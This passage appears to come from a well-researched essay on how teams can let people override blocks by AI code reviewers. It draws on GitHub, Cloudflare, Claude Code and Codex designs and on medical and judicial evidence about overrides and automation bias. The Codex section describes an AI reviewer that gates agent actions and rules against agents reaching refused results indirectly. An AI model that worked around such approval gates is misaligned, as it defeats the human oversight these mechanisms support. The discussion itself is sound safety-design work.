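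Free text is hard to check automatically, so Google attaches a reference, such as the number of a bug report or a customer's case, to many sensitive actions. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, a program can confirm that the case belongs to that customer. The shop could ask for an incident number with every override, and a program could confirm that the incident was still open and concerned payments.

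The remaining settings are what the team records, how much the override lets through and when it ends. Earthly's *bypasses* documents all of them for Lunar, a tool that enforces a company's engineering rules. Each entry in Lunar's log has fields for the person, the reason, and the check, commit and pull request that the override covers. An override can apply to one check or to every blocking check at a gate. Merging and release are separate gates, so permission to merge a change doesn't extend to releasing it. Lunar lets authors override blocks on their own work but marks those entries. It keeps every entry, including those for expired or revoked overrides.

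In Lunar, an override made by commenting on a pull request covers a single commit, and the gate applies again as soon as the author pushes another. This limit is sensible because the person who approved the earlier code hasn't approved the new changes. Overrides created from the command line expire after a set time, which is at most two weeks unless the company changes the limit. Google's grants of temporary access typically last less than a day.

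Expiry prevents further use of the permission but doesn't undo code that has already merged, so a team also needs a deadline for someone to check or reverse the released work.

### Four working designs

Cloudflare's "break glass" comment is the quickest of the four, since a human reviewer can use it to force an approval even when the language models are down. Cloudflare built it for urgent fixes and tracks each use.

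Companies use the term "break-glass", which comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass, for many kinds of emergency access. Barrett and colleagues recommend limiting this access to a small group, generally the engineers who keep the system running. They also recommend monitoring every use and testing the mechanism regularly. A team at Google might review the past week's uses at its weekly meeting. Colleagues know the work well enough to notice unusual uses, such as someone repeatedly opening a resource they don't seem to need.

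GitHub can stop a developer from uploading code that contains a secret, meaning a password or access key. Contributors can bypass the block at their own discretion unless their organisation turns on the arrangement described in GitHub's *Delegated bypass for push protection*. Under that arrangement, the organisation's owners, its security managers and the people on a list can bypass the block themselves, and everyone else has to file a request.

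GitHub's *Bypass requests for push protection* describes what happens after a contributor asks to override a block. The designated reviewers get an email with a link to the request, which shows who tried to upload the code, when, to which repository and in which file. The request expires if they don't approve or deny it within seven days. If they approve it, the contributor can upload the commit with the secret in it. If they deny it, the contributor has to remove the secret. The seven-day limit doesn't apply to how long an approved secret can stay in the code. An organisation can also have an app decide requests automatically. That saves reviewers' time, but a team that wants a person to make the final decision on contested blocks would send those requests to reviewers instead.

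In GitHub's code quality gate, a program scans each pull request against fixed rules and labels each finding an error, a warning or a note. The administrator chooses how severe a finding must be to block the merge. According to GitHub's *Resolving a block on your pull request*, the block clears when people have fixed or dismissed every finding at or above that level. The gate has no separate override command. Copilot's comments appear alongside these findings, and people resolve them separately.

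On GitHub, anyone who can change a repository's code can dismiss a code quality finding. GitHub's *Fixing code quality findings on a pull request* suggests some reasons for doing so: the finding is a false positive, it concerns old code that nobody maintains, or it is a known exception to the team's standards. Someone who dismisses a finding as a false positive is claiming that the program made a mistake, as in an appeal. Someone who dismisses it for either of the other reasons is letting the work through even though the finding may be accurate, as in an override. A team that copies this design for an AI reviewer should record the two kinds of dismissal separately.

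The same gate is stricter about test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. If a team requires 50% and a pull request has 22%, the author has to add or change tests until it reaches 50%. This is reasonable for a measurement, which leaves little to argue about, but an author may have good grounds to dispute an AI reviewer's prediction that a stranger could cancel a payment.

The fourth design concerns reviews on GitHub, where a reviewer who requests changes can hold up a pull request until that same reviewer approves it. GitHub's *Dismissing reviews on Pull Requests* explains that a reviewer might go on holiday after requesting changes, and the work could be stuck for days even though the author had dealt with every concern. GitHub therefore let collaborators dismiss the review, which turns it into an ordinary comment. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, anyone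 with permission to change the repository can do this by default when the reviewer isn't available.

Since 2017, teams using GitHub's older branch settings have been able to limit who can dismiss reviews or remove dismissal altogether (GitHub, 2017). On 7 July 2026, GitHub added a similar limit to rulesets, its newer and recommended way to protect code. Administrators can now choose which users, teams and apps may dismiss a review (GitHub, *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*, 2026). If a team's AI reviewer blocks work by requesting changes, this list determines who can lift the block. The team could list its security engineers and leave out most authors.

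| Design | Who can use it | Who else must agree | What it clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-glass comment | A human reviewer | Nobody | The AI reviewer's whole verdict |
| Bypass of a blocked secret | Owners, security managers and listed people | Nobody for them; a designated reviewer for everyone else | The block on the secret |
| Dismissal of a finding | Anyone who can change the code | Nobody | One finding |
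| Dismissal of a review | Anyone who can change the code, or only those on a list | Nobody | One reviewer's request for changes |

Having people dismiss findings one by one makes them look at each finding, which is worth a few minutes when the work isn't urgent. During an outage, it is better to let someone override the block with a single comment, provided that person knows what the AI reviewer found.

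### Permission rules for coding agents

Companies have also had to decide when a person may lift a restriction on an AI system. Coding agents run commands, edit files and connect to other computers, and their makers supply detailed rules about which of these actions need a person's consent.

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has three kinds of rules. An "allow" rule lets the agent act without asking, an "ask" rule makes it stop for the user's approval, and a "deny" rule forbids the action. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broader deny rule. For example, if a company denies every command that controls its Amazon cloud account, a developer can't add a rule to allow one harmless command that only lists files.

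Approvals last for different lengths of time. If the user lets Claude Code edit files without asking again, that permission ends with the session. For a shell command, such as the one that runs the tests, the user can save a rule that also covers later sessions in the same repository. Some prompts offer only one-time approval.

Administrators can set limits that users can't lift. In Claude Code, they can also make the program ignore permission rules that users and projects have written, and Anthropic's documentation includes an example of this. OpenAI's own staff can approve a Codex action once or for the session, but they can't override the requirements that administrators set (OpenAI, 2026). The company also logs approval decisions, and its security team uses the logs to work out why an agent did something unusual.

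Codex can also put an AI reviewer between the agent and the user, which makes it the closest parallel to a blocked pull request. The agent normally works inside a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. When it requests an action outside those limits, a second agent approves or refuses the request. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the first agent receives the reasons for a refusal and must either find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user.

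The user can then override the refusal, but the approval covers only that exact action, for one retry in the same context. The retry goes back to the AI reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't allow the user to authorize that kind of action.

Several of these ideas would work for code written by people. An override could cover one finding on one commit, for example, and a company could reserve some kinds of finding for its security engineers. The override should also be a setting in the software that controls merging, as permissions are in Claude Code. Instructions to Claude affect what it tries to do, but they don't change what Claude Code permits. Similarly, an engineer might persuade the AI reviewer to withdraw a finding, but telling it that a manager has agreed shouldn't count as an override.

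If the AI reviewer in OpenAI's Codex times out, the agent gets a message that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. An engineer whose review times out should get the same message, along with the name of a person who can decide.

Other rules make sense only for agents. Codex interrupts an agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last fifty reviews in that turn. This limit prevents endless repeated requests, but an engineer who objects for a third time may have information the AI reviewer lacks. OpenAI also instructs agents not to pursue a refused result by indirect means. An engineer should obey a valid block too, but is entitled to appeal, or to move the disputed function into a separate pull request and release the rest.

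Limits that users can't lift need the most care. When a company refuses an agent permission, a person still has the task and can decide what to do. When a gate stops an engineer, someone else in the company has to decide, and the engineer needs to know who. A manager, unlike an agent, can also be held responsible for overriding a correct finding.

### Gates that nobody may override

Some companies sell gates that no one may override. In *Should AI Code Review Be Mandatory or Optional at First?*, an article for the code-review vendor CodeAnt AI, Sood (2026) recommends the company's gates for security vulnerabilities, failed tests and breaches of standards. "No human approval can override these gates", Sood writes, and this is supposed to make it safe for teams to drop some human review.

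Later in the same article, Sood considers an urgent fix that the gate blocks because it lowers test coverage by 2%. Sood advises letting technical leads override quality gates if they give a justification, and creating a task to repair the problem within 48 hours. Sood also suggests a separate route for urgent fixes that still scans for security problems but doesn't block on coverage. Perhaps Sood means that only the security gates should be absolute, which would be more defensible, but the earlier sentence covers all gates.

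There's a good case for a block that nobody can override when the harm is permanent and easy to avoid. Suppose an engineer is about to publish code that contains the password to the shop's customer database. Strangers could copy the password within minutes, and deleting it from the code afterwards wouldn't undo that. Removing it before publication takes the engineer little longer than asking for an exception. A ban on overrides also protects junior staff, because a manager can't pressure them to use a power they don't have.

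Even this gate needs appeals, because a string that looks like a password may be made-up test data. Somebody who confirms that is correcting a mistake, not approving the publication of a real password. An AI reviewer that judges whole systems will make more such mistakes than a program that looks for passwords, so an absolute ban on overrides would do more harm there.

An override is easiest to justify when every minute of delay does damage and the team can reverse a bad change. Two failures at Cloudflare show how a company's own protections can slow a repair. On 18 November 2025, its network had serious trouble delivering traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December it failed again for about 25 minutes, affecting 28% of the applications behind it. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both cases. Some internal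 tools were also down because they depended on systems that had failed. The security systems controlled access and did not review code, but an AI veto that staff can't override during an outage would cause the same kind of delay.

Cloudflare already had emergency procedures, but only a handful of people could use them and they covered few tools. It has since created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 people. An emergency procedure may therefore be of little use if the people on duty can't use it or have never practised it.

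The same failures are also evidence for gates. Both began when Cloudflare sent a configuration change to its whole network at once, without the gradual release and automatic checks that its software updates go through. In December the company had good reason to hurry, because it was protecting customers from a newly discovered vulnerability, but a staged release would still have limited the damage.

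Google takes a position between the two. For its most critical services, nobody may act alone even in an emergency, and a security team audits every grant of access. The one exception is when Google's own controls have locked everyone out. Google stores the keys for direct access to machines in that situation offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and it logs complete transcripts of what people do with them. A company with four engineers may be unable to find a second person in an emergency, while one with staff awake all over the world usually can.

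A gate can also require human review every time but leave the outcome open. In its account of the repairs, Cloudflare says that when the AI reviewer flags a possible breach of its engineering rules, the change needs additional manual review, without exception and in every part of the codebase.

Which rule is best depends mainly on what waiting costs and whether the team could undo a bad change.

| Cost of waiting | Undoing a bad change | Example | Who could release the work |
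|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy | A page layout that the AI reviewer thinks is untidy | The author, with a reason |
| Low | Hard | A real password in public code | Nobody; the author removes the password |
| High | Easy | A repair to a product page that won't load | The engineer on call, with a check in the morning |
| High | Hard | The payment fix | Two people, for one finding on one commit |

The last row is the difficult case because both mistakes have serious consequences. Requiring two people to approve an override is a reasonable compromise only if the second person is available.

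### The payment fix at 3 a.m.

Suppose the AI reviewer blocks the payment fix at 3 a.m., while the shop is double-charging three customers a minute. This time the engineer can't split the fix, because the code that stops the double charges relies on the new cancellation function. Adding the missing check would take until the afternoon, since only the gateway has the permissions information.

Under a design like Cloudflare's, a colleague on night duty reads the fix and all the AI reviewer's findings, because a forced approval covers all of them, and then comments "break glass". The fix is live at 3:20, after 60 more double charges. Nobody has looked at the gateway yet, and the security engineer will do that at 9 a.m.

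The second design adapts GitHub's bypass requests to the AI reviewer. The engineer isn't on the list of people who can override a security finding, and instead files a request that covers this finding on this commit. Email is enough when a request about a blocked secret can wait until morning, but here the shop has to wake a security engineer by phone. The security engineer reads the gateway's code and confirms that it covers the new function. The fix goes live at 3:40, after 120 double charges. Because the security engineer also found that the block was wrong, the team should record a successful appeal as well as an override.

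If nobody answers the phone until 8 a.m., the fix goes live at 8:20. By then the shop has charged 960 customers twice, 900 more than under the first design.

The slower design is worth the delay if the AI reviewer is likely enough to be right. Suppose that without a rule in the gateway, strangers would cancel 600 payments before 9 a.m., that a cancelled payment is as bad as a double charge, and that the security engineer could add a missing rule without further delay. Waiting 20 minutes would allow 60 double charges but prevent 600 cancellations if the hole is real, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real hole is above 10%. Waiting until 8 a.m. would allow 900 double charges, which is worse than 600 cancellations, so the shop should release the fix even if everyone is certain that the AI reviewer is right.

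But the two harms are probably not equal. The shop can refund a double charge, but it may never recover goods it sent out before a stranger cancelled the payment. If the hole would do ten times as much damage, the 20-minute wait is worthwhile above a 1% chance, and waiting until 8 a.m. above 15%. Nobody will know these numbers at 3 a.m., so the shop has to decide in advance which findings justify waking someone and how long to wait for an answer.

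The shop could combine the two designs. The engineer calls the security engineer and then a named substitute. If neither answers within 15 minutes, the engineer and the colleague on duty may together override this one finding. The fix would then be live by 3:35, after 105 double charges. Until a security engineer has read the gateway's code, the engineer or the colleague watches for unusual cancellations, ready to take the function down. Sood's 48 hours may be soon enough to repair a small drop in test coverage, but the shop should check for a hole in its payment service before the day's customers arrive.

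## What happens when overrides are easy and when they are barred

Software teams have published very little about how people use overrides. Hospitals have counted overrides for more than twenty years, and economists have studied managers and judges who go against a computer's recommendation. In these fields, people often stop reading warnings they can dismiss with a click, but a warning that is hard to dismiss can delay treatment a patient needs.

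### Drug alerts that doctors can dismiss

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software compares the order with the patient's record. It may warn that the patient is allergic to the drug or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can usually dismiss the alert in seconds by picking a reason from a list or typing one, and nobody else has to agree.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of these alerts and found that the average share of alerts overridden ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. For warnings that two drugs interact badly, the average was still 90% in a pooled estimate from 2024, even after changes that had greatly reduced the number of alerts.

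Such a rate could mean that doctors are careless or that the alerts are poor. To find out, most of the studies had pharmacists or doctors read patients' charts and judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The results depend heavily on what the alert was about. The ranges below come from the review's table of studies, and its summary gives somewhat different limits.

| Subject of the alert | Share of overrides judged appropriate, lowest to highest study |
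|---|---|
| A recorded allergy | 83% to 100% |
| A drug that duplicates another | 82% to 98% |
| The dose | 44% to 89% |
| An interaction between two drugs | 0% to 84% |
| Weak kidneys | 12% to 88% |
| The patient's old age | 14% to 57% |

Doctors are nearly always right to override allergy alerts, often because the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction. The share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate varies widely, partly because hospitals warn about different drug combinations and researchers set their own criteria. The reviewers who judged the overrides agreed closely with one another, but they saw only the patients' charts, and some studies checked very few overrides.

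Doctors may accept more alerts when a hospital chooses them carefully. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had tried to screen out unimportant warnings. Staff accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts. The researchers checked 496 overrides by the 62 people who overrode alerts most often and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The other overrides exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The study had no comparison group, so the screening may not explain the higher acceptance.

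Inappropriate overrides seem dangerous. In one intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues describe, 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries followed every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 for every 100 appropriate ones. The patients in the first group may already have been sicker, and only 5 of the 23 studies looked at harm. Still, a hospital that took a 90% override rate as proof that its alerts were worthless could be seriously mistaken.

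An override also doesn't mean that the doctor ignored the warning. According to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a doctor may dismiss an alert and then stop one of the drugs or order a heart trace. In the paper's survey, 88.4% of respondents rated the system at least moderately useful, although doctors overrode most of the system's alerts. Similarly, an engineer might override a block at night and add the missing check in the morning, but a count of overrides would not distinguish this from ignoring the block.

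It is less clear whether drug interaction alerts make patients healthier. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of studies up to the end of 2024, starts from the premise that this benefit is unproven.

### How false alarms lead people to dismiss true ones

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each alert as the number of alerts grows. If most alerts are false, dismissing them becomes a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that doctors then overlook the true ones too.

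*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* explains this as a shift from deliberate thinking to quick rules of thumb. It cites a study of nurses in British hospitals in which those who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them and felt less vigilant than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses rated their own vigilance, and the data came from a single point in time, so the study can't show that the alerts were the cause.

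There is no agreed number of false alarms that people can tolerate, but one large medical centre's new system clearly produced too many. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, the system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found that 92% of them were clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and chose alerts more selectively for its replacement. This cut the number of alerts by 75%, and staff accepted the replacement more readily.

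Suppose the shop's AI reviewer were equally poor and blocked 100 changes, of which 8 were faulty. An engineer who overrode every block without reading it would be right 92 times. Spending 15 minutes on each block would take 25 hours and find the 8 faults. If the platform team could remove 75 wrongful blocks without losing a correct one, reading the remaining 25 would take just over six hours and find the same faults. About one block in three would then be correct, so the engineer would have a much better reason to read each one.

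A single rule can cause much of the alert fatigue. *Overall performance* describes a study in which more than half of the alerts warned against combining one nausea drug with other drugs that affect the heart's rhythm. Doctors overrode 96.5% of these alerts, so that rule was the obvious one to address first.

Hospitals also try to limit fatigue by making only the most serious alerts hard to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a hospital with three levels of alert.

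| Level | Prescriptions flagged | Prescriptions stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

The levels cover different problems, so some of the gap presumably reflects how serious each problem was. We therefore can't conclude that making every reminder mandatory would stop 97% of those prescriptions, or that it should. But the reminders interrupted staff about 100 times for each prescription they stopped. If an AI reviewer comments on minor faults just as often, engineers could be learning to skim its blocks too.

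### A trial of an alert that was hard to override

The best evidence on barring overrides comes from a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues ran at two medical centres in Philadelphia and published in 2010. It tested an alert about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes bleeding complications much more likely. According to Penn Medicine, Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, so the alert was a good candidate for a strict rule.

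The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. For the first group, a "nearly hard stop" blocked any order that would combine the drugs unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The second group kept the hospitals' usual arrangement, which relied on a pharmacist to intervene.

The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By this measure, 111 of the 194 alerts in the first group (57.2%) succeeded, compared with only 20 of the 148 in the second (13.5%). Even with the stricter alert, clinicians often reordered the drug within ten minutes.

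After six months the university's ethics board stopped the trial because four patients in the first group had to wait for drugs they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The People's Pharmacy reports that some patients waited up to three days because the alert had interrupted the prescriber, who then became distracted. Penn Medicine says that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people". HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* reports that the physician David Bates, in an editorial published with the trial, found the antibiotic delays especially worrying.

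The same ethics board had at first rejected the trial for the opposite reason. It thought the strict alert was so obviously effective that withholding it from the other group would be unethical.

If clinicians in the first group had dropped orders at the second group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 of their 194. They dropped 111, so the strict alert stopped about 85 additional orders, with one known delay for every 21 of those. With so few alerts, the trial could hardly have shown how many serious bleeds this prevented, so it doesn't settle whether patients were better or worse off on balance.

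The researchers also counted it as a success whenever a clinician gave up on ordering a drug, whether the order would have created a harmful combination or the patient needed the drug. A software team would make the same mistake if it judged its AI reviewer by how many blocked changes developers abandon. Some of those developers will have had a good fix but run out of patience, or started on something else and forgotten it.

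When the trial's results came out, an order for both drugs at the two hospitals prompted a pharmacist to call the doctor. About 300 patients a year still received both, sometimes for a good reason, such as having HIV. Because the pharmacist can discuss the particular patient with the doctor, the call is closer to a quick appeal than to a ban.

### When emergency access becomes routine

Some overrides are easy to use but are logged, in the hope that people will save them for emergencies. Hospitals commonly control access to patient records this way. Staff get access according to their role, so a nurse on the heart ward can open the records of patients there. If a patient from another ward needs help, the nurse can open that patient's records by giving a reason, and the system logs this.

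Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that used such exceptions. People used them so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. Checking the logs for misuse was not feasible because they were huge and many of the reasons people gave were standard phrases or uninformative.

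Other Norwegian hospitals had the same problem. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, cites counts in which exceptions made up about 15% of record openings at one large hospital in Oslo and 17% at a group of eight hospitals. A third of the heaviest users at the Oslo hospital did not consciously choose among the listed reasons. Staff there looked up records more than a million times in October 2010. If 15% of those lookups were exceptions, the hospital would have had about 150,000 to check for that month.

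Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, examined access to electronic patient records at four hospital trusts in its 2014 report *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*. The trusts' systems accepted any word, or even a single character, as a reason for access. None of the trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative. The auditors concluded that it would be almost a matter of chance whether a trust discovered staff snooping in records.

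Portuguese law allows only certain specialists to read genetic reports. From May 2009, a hospital in Porto showed everyone else a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and made them give a reason before going further. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, a later study by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, covers the hospital's log up to the end of 2012. People outside the authorised group made 5,608 attempts to open a report, or 91% of all attempts. They went ahead in 3,071 cases (55%) and gave up in 2,537 (45%).

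The notice clearly made people hesitate, but the log doesn't show whether those who gave up had been snooping or had a patient to treat. Most of them closed the browser, and some may have come back later. Of the people who typed their own reason, 52% wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. If they were telling the truth, the hospital was making doctors break a rule to read results they had ordered, and it needed to correct its list of authorised staff. One of the three heaviest users typed much the same sentence 124 times.

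Software can do some of the checking. Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital in which a program scored about 7.3 million record openings for unusual patterns. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and managers followed up 29.

Logging can also discourage people from using an override when they should. In a survey of 395 Norwegian health workers cited by Hystad, 17.6% admitted reading a patient's record at least once without a professional reason. But 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would show it. An engineer who expects trouble over every override may likewise leave a harmful block in place.

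### Do people override for good reasons?

In the hospital studies, researchers judged overrides mainly by reading charts. Economists have instead compared the results of overruling a computer's recommendation with the results of following it.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to an earlier version of the study, the test was introduced at different times across 131 locations. Managers could still hire people against the test's recommendation. When managers had similar applicants to choose from, those who seemed to go against the test more often made worse hires on average. If they had made these exceptions because they knew something the test missed, their hires should have been better. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased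 or mistaken.

The result is an average, so some of the exceptions may still have been right. The study also judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, which matters a lot in high-turnover jobs but isn't the only sign of a good employee.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges receive a recommendation from an algorithm that predicts misconduct. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

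These results are hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it by comparing judges. Software teams have a similar difficulty with changes that never merge, although they can run the code on a test copy.

The more successful judges seemed to make better use of relevant information the algorithm didn't have, and to react less strongly to dramatic events. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, but it fits the payment fix well. An engineer who overrides because the gateway checks permissions knows something the AI reviewer missed, unlike one who overrides because last week's block was ridiculous.

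A team could therefore ask people who override a block what information they had that the AI reviewer lacked, instead of just asking for a reason. "Urgent" would not answer that question, though it might still justify an override. The Norwegian audits suggest that even a well-worded question achieves little unless somebody reads the answers.

### How far the comparison with software goes

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether people who override an AI code reviewer are right to do so, or to compare easy overrides with barred ones. The closest figure is Cloudflare's count of 288 "break glass" comments in a month, but without the number of blocks, we can't calculate an override rate to compare with the hospitals' 90%.

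Evidence from other fields has to fill the gap, and they differ from software in ways that affect how much an override can cost.

| Override | When a mistake shows | Whether people can undo it | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a drug despite an alert | Often within hours or days | They can stop the drug, but the injury may last | The patient |
| Opening a restricted record | Perhaps never | No, the person has read it | The patient |
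| Hiring against a test | After weeks or months | Yes, at some cost | The employer and the applicant who lost out |
| Releasing a defendant against a recommendation | After weeks or months | They can detain the defendant again, but not undo a crime | The public |
| Merging a blocked change | Minutes for a crash, possibly months for a security hole | They can usually remove the code, but not always its effects | Customers |

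Easy overrides are much less risky in software than in a hospital when faults show quickly and do little lasting damage. If an engineer overrides a block on a page layout and the page breaks, a colleague can restore the old version within hours. The payment fix is closer to the drug alerts, because a stranger's cancellations could cost the shop money it never recovers. As in a hospital, the person who overrides the block also isn't the one who suffers most from a mistake.

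The lesson about false alarms probably transfers best, since it depends on people's attention rather than anything specific to medicine. OpenAI and Cloudflare both limit what their reviewers report for this reason. We can only guess how many wrongful blocks engineers will tolerate. They may see a few blocks a week, while a doctor sees dozens of alerts a day, and an AI reviewer can give specific reasons for each block. These differences could keep engineers paying attention for longer, but nobody has tested this.

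Strom's trial gives software teams good reason to look for delayed work whenever they make a block hard to override. Its numbers are a poor guide to how much they will find, because the trial tested one well-established rule about two drugs, while an AI reviewer makes many kinds of judgement, some much less reliable. A ban on overrides would probably delay more good work in software than it did in the trial, though a delayed code change usually matters less than a delayed antibiotic.

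The experience with patient records applies only partly here. Engineers will probably also use an emergency route routinely if the normal rules don't fit their work, and they will type whatever the reason box accepts. But Cloudflare's 288 overrides come to about ten a day for the whole company, so one person could read them all, which was never possible with 150,000 a month.

It is very uncertain whether engineers override as badly as the hiring managers and most of the judges did. The managers and judges were predicting how people would behave over the following months, while a dispute about code often depends on a fact that an engineer can look up. Engineers could therefore be considerably better at overriding, at least when they take the time to check. A company with many teams could test this by giving a random half an easy override and the other half a slow one. It would have to count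 the faults that got through and the good changes that were delayed, and be ready to stop early, as the ethics board did in Philadelphia.

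## Whether the human reviewer really decides

Suppose the engineer appeals against the block on the payment fix. A security engineer opens the AI reviewer's report, finds no permission check on the line it names, and upholds the block two minutes later. The team's records show a completed appeal with a person's name on it, but the security engineer never opened the gateway's code and only repeated the AI reviewer's mistake. An override can also go through without a real review if the second person approves it because a colleague asked.

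### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead to an omission error, in which a person fails to act on a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a colleague merges a security hole because the AI reviewer found nothing. It can also lead to a commission error, in which a person follows the machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong, as when the security engineer upholds the wrongful block.

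Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the figures show how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

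Programmers have similar trouble with technical claims. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman et al., 2026), 86 programmers judged short statements written by a language model about what a piece of code should return. They correctly judged 74% of the correct statements but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. They were about equally confident in both cases. Adding an explanation in plain English didn't help overall, and poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation. The statements came from old models, but the task is close to what an appeal requires.

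People also miss faults in work that a coding agent has done for them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted faults that the automatic tests didn't catch, and told the 36 participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They caught half the hidden faults when the agent had visibly failed the previous task, but only one of 11 when it had completed a task correctly in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that one visible mistake by the AI doesn't keep people alert for long.

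Some people are instead biased against AI. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) had 125 participants choose between two AI-written security fixes, then falsely told them that a human had written one. Most participants ignored the label, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted that the label was the reason. Likewise, an appeal reviewer might lift a correct block because they dislike the AI.

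### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human oversight can do harm if people can't carry it out. Of the 41 policies Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green found little evidence that any of these approaches work. People often follow wrong recommendations and override right ones, as the hiring managers and most of the bail judges did. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

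Green's second claim is therefore that if the oversight doesn't work but everyone assumes it does, an agency can adopt a flawed system that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject. In Green's main example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's risk score in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a risk score is pointless unless it can change sentences, so it needs to be good enough to justify changing them.

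Reviewers' skills are also poorly matched to the task. Agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Green would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. A software team doesn't need public approval, but it should have the same kind of evidence. If engineers complain about wrongful blocks, the platform team should be able to show that the people hearing appeals can tell wrongful blocks from correct ones, not just that an appeal button exists.

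### When human review adds accuracy

Much of Green's evidence, like the hiring and bail studies, concerns predictions about people, whereas an appeal about code often depends on a fact that someone can look up. Reviewers sometimes correct predictions too, and Green cites a child-welfare agency whose staff caught many of an algorithm's errors.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree that oversight fails easily but treat this as a design problem. In their framework, success depends on the overseer's skills and motivation, the technology, and the organisation, including how much time it allows. They also distinguish catching errors from the harder goal of having a person and an AI together outperform either alone. An appeal mainly requires the person to catch errors.

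In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, looked at an AI's answer and its sources, and then answered again. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

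The physicians may still have done no better than the AI alone, which was right on about 87.5% of the 192 questions for which its accuracy can be calculated from the paper's figures. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial with a similar result, in which AI help improved diagnosis but doctors with AI didn't automatically beat the AI alone.

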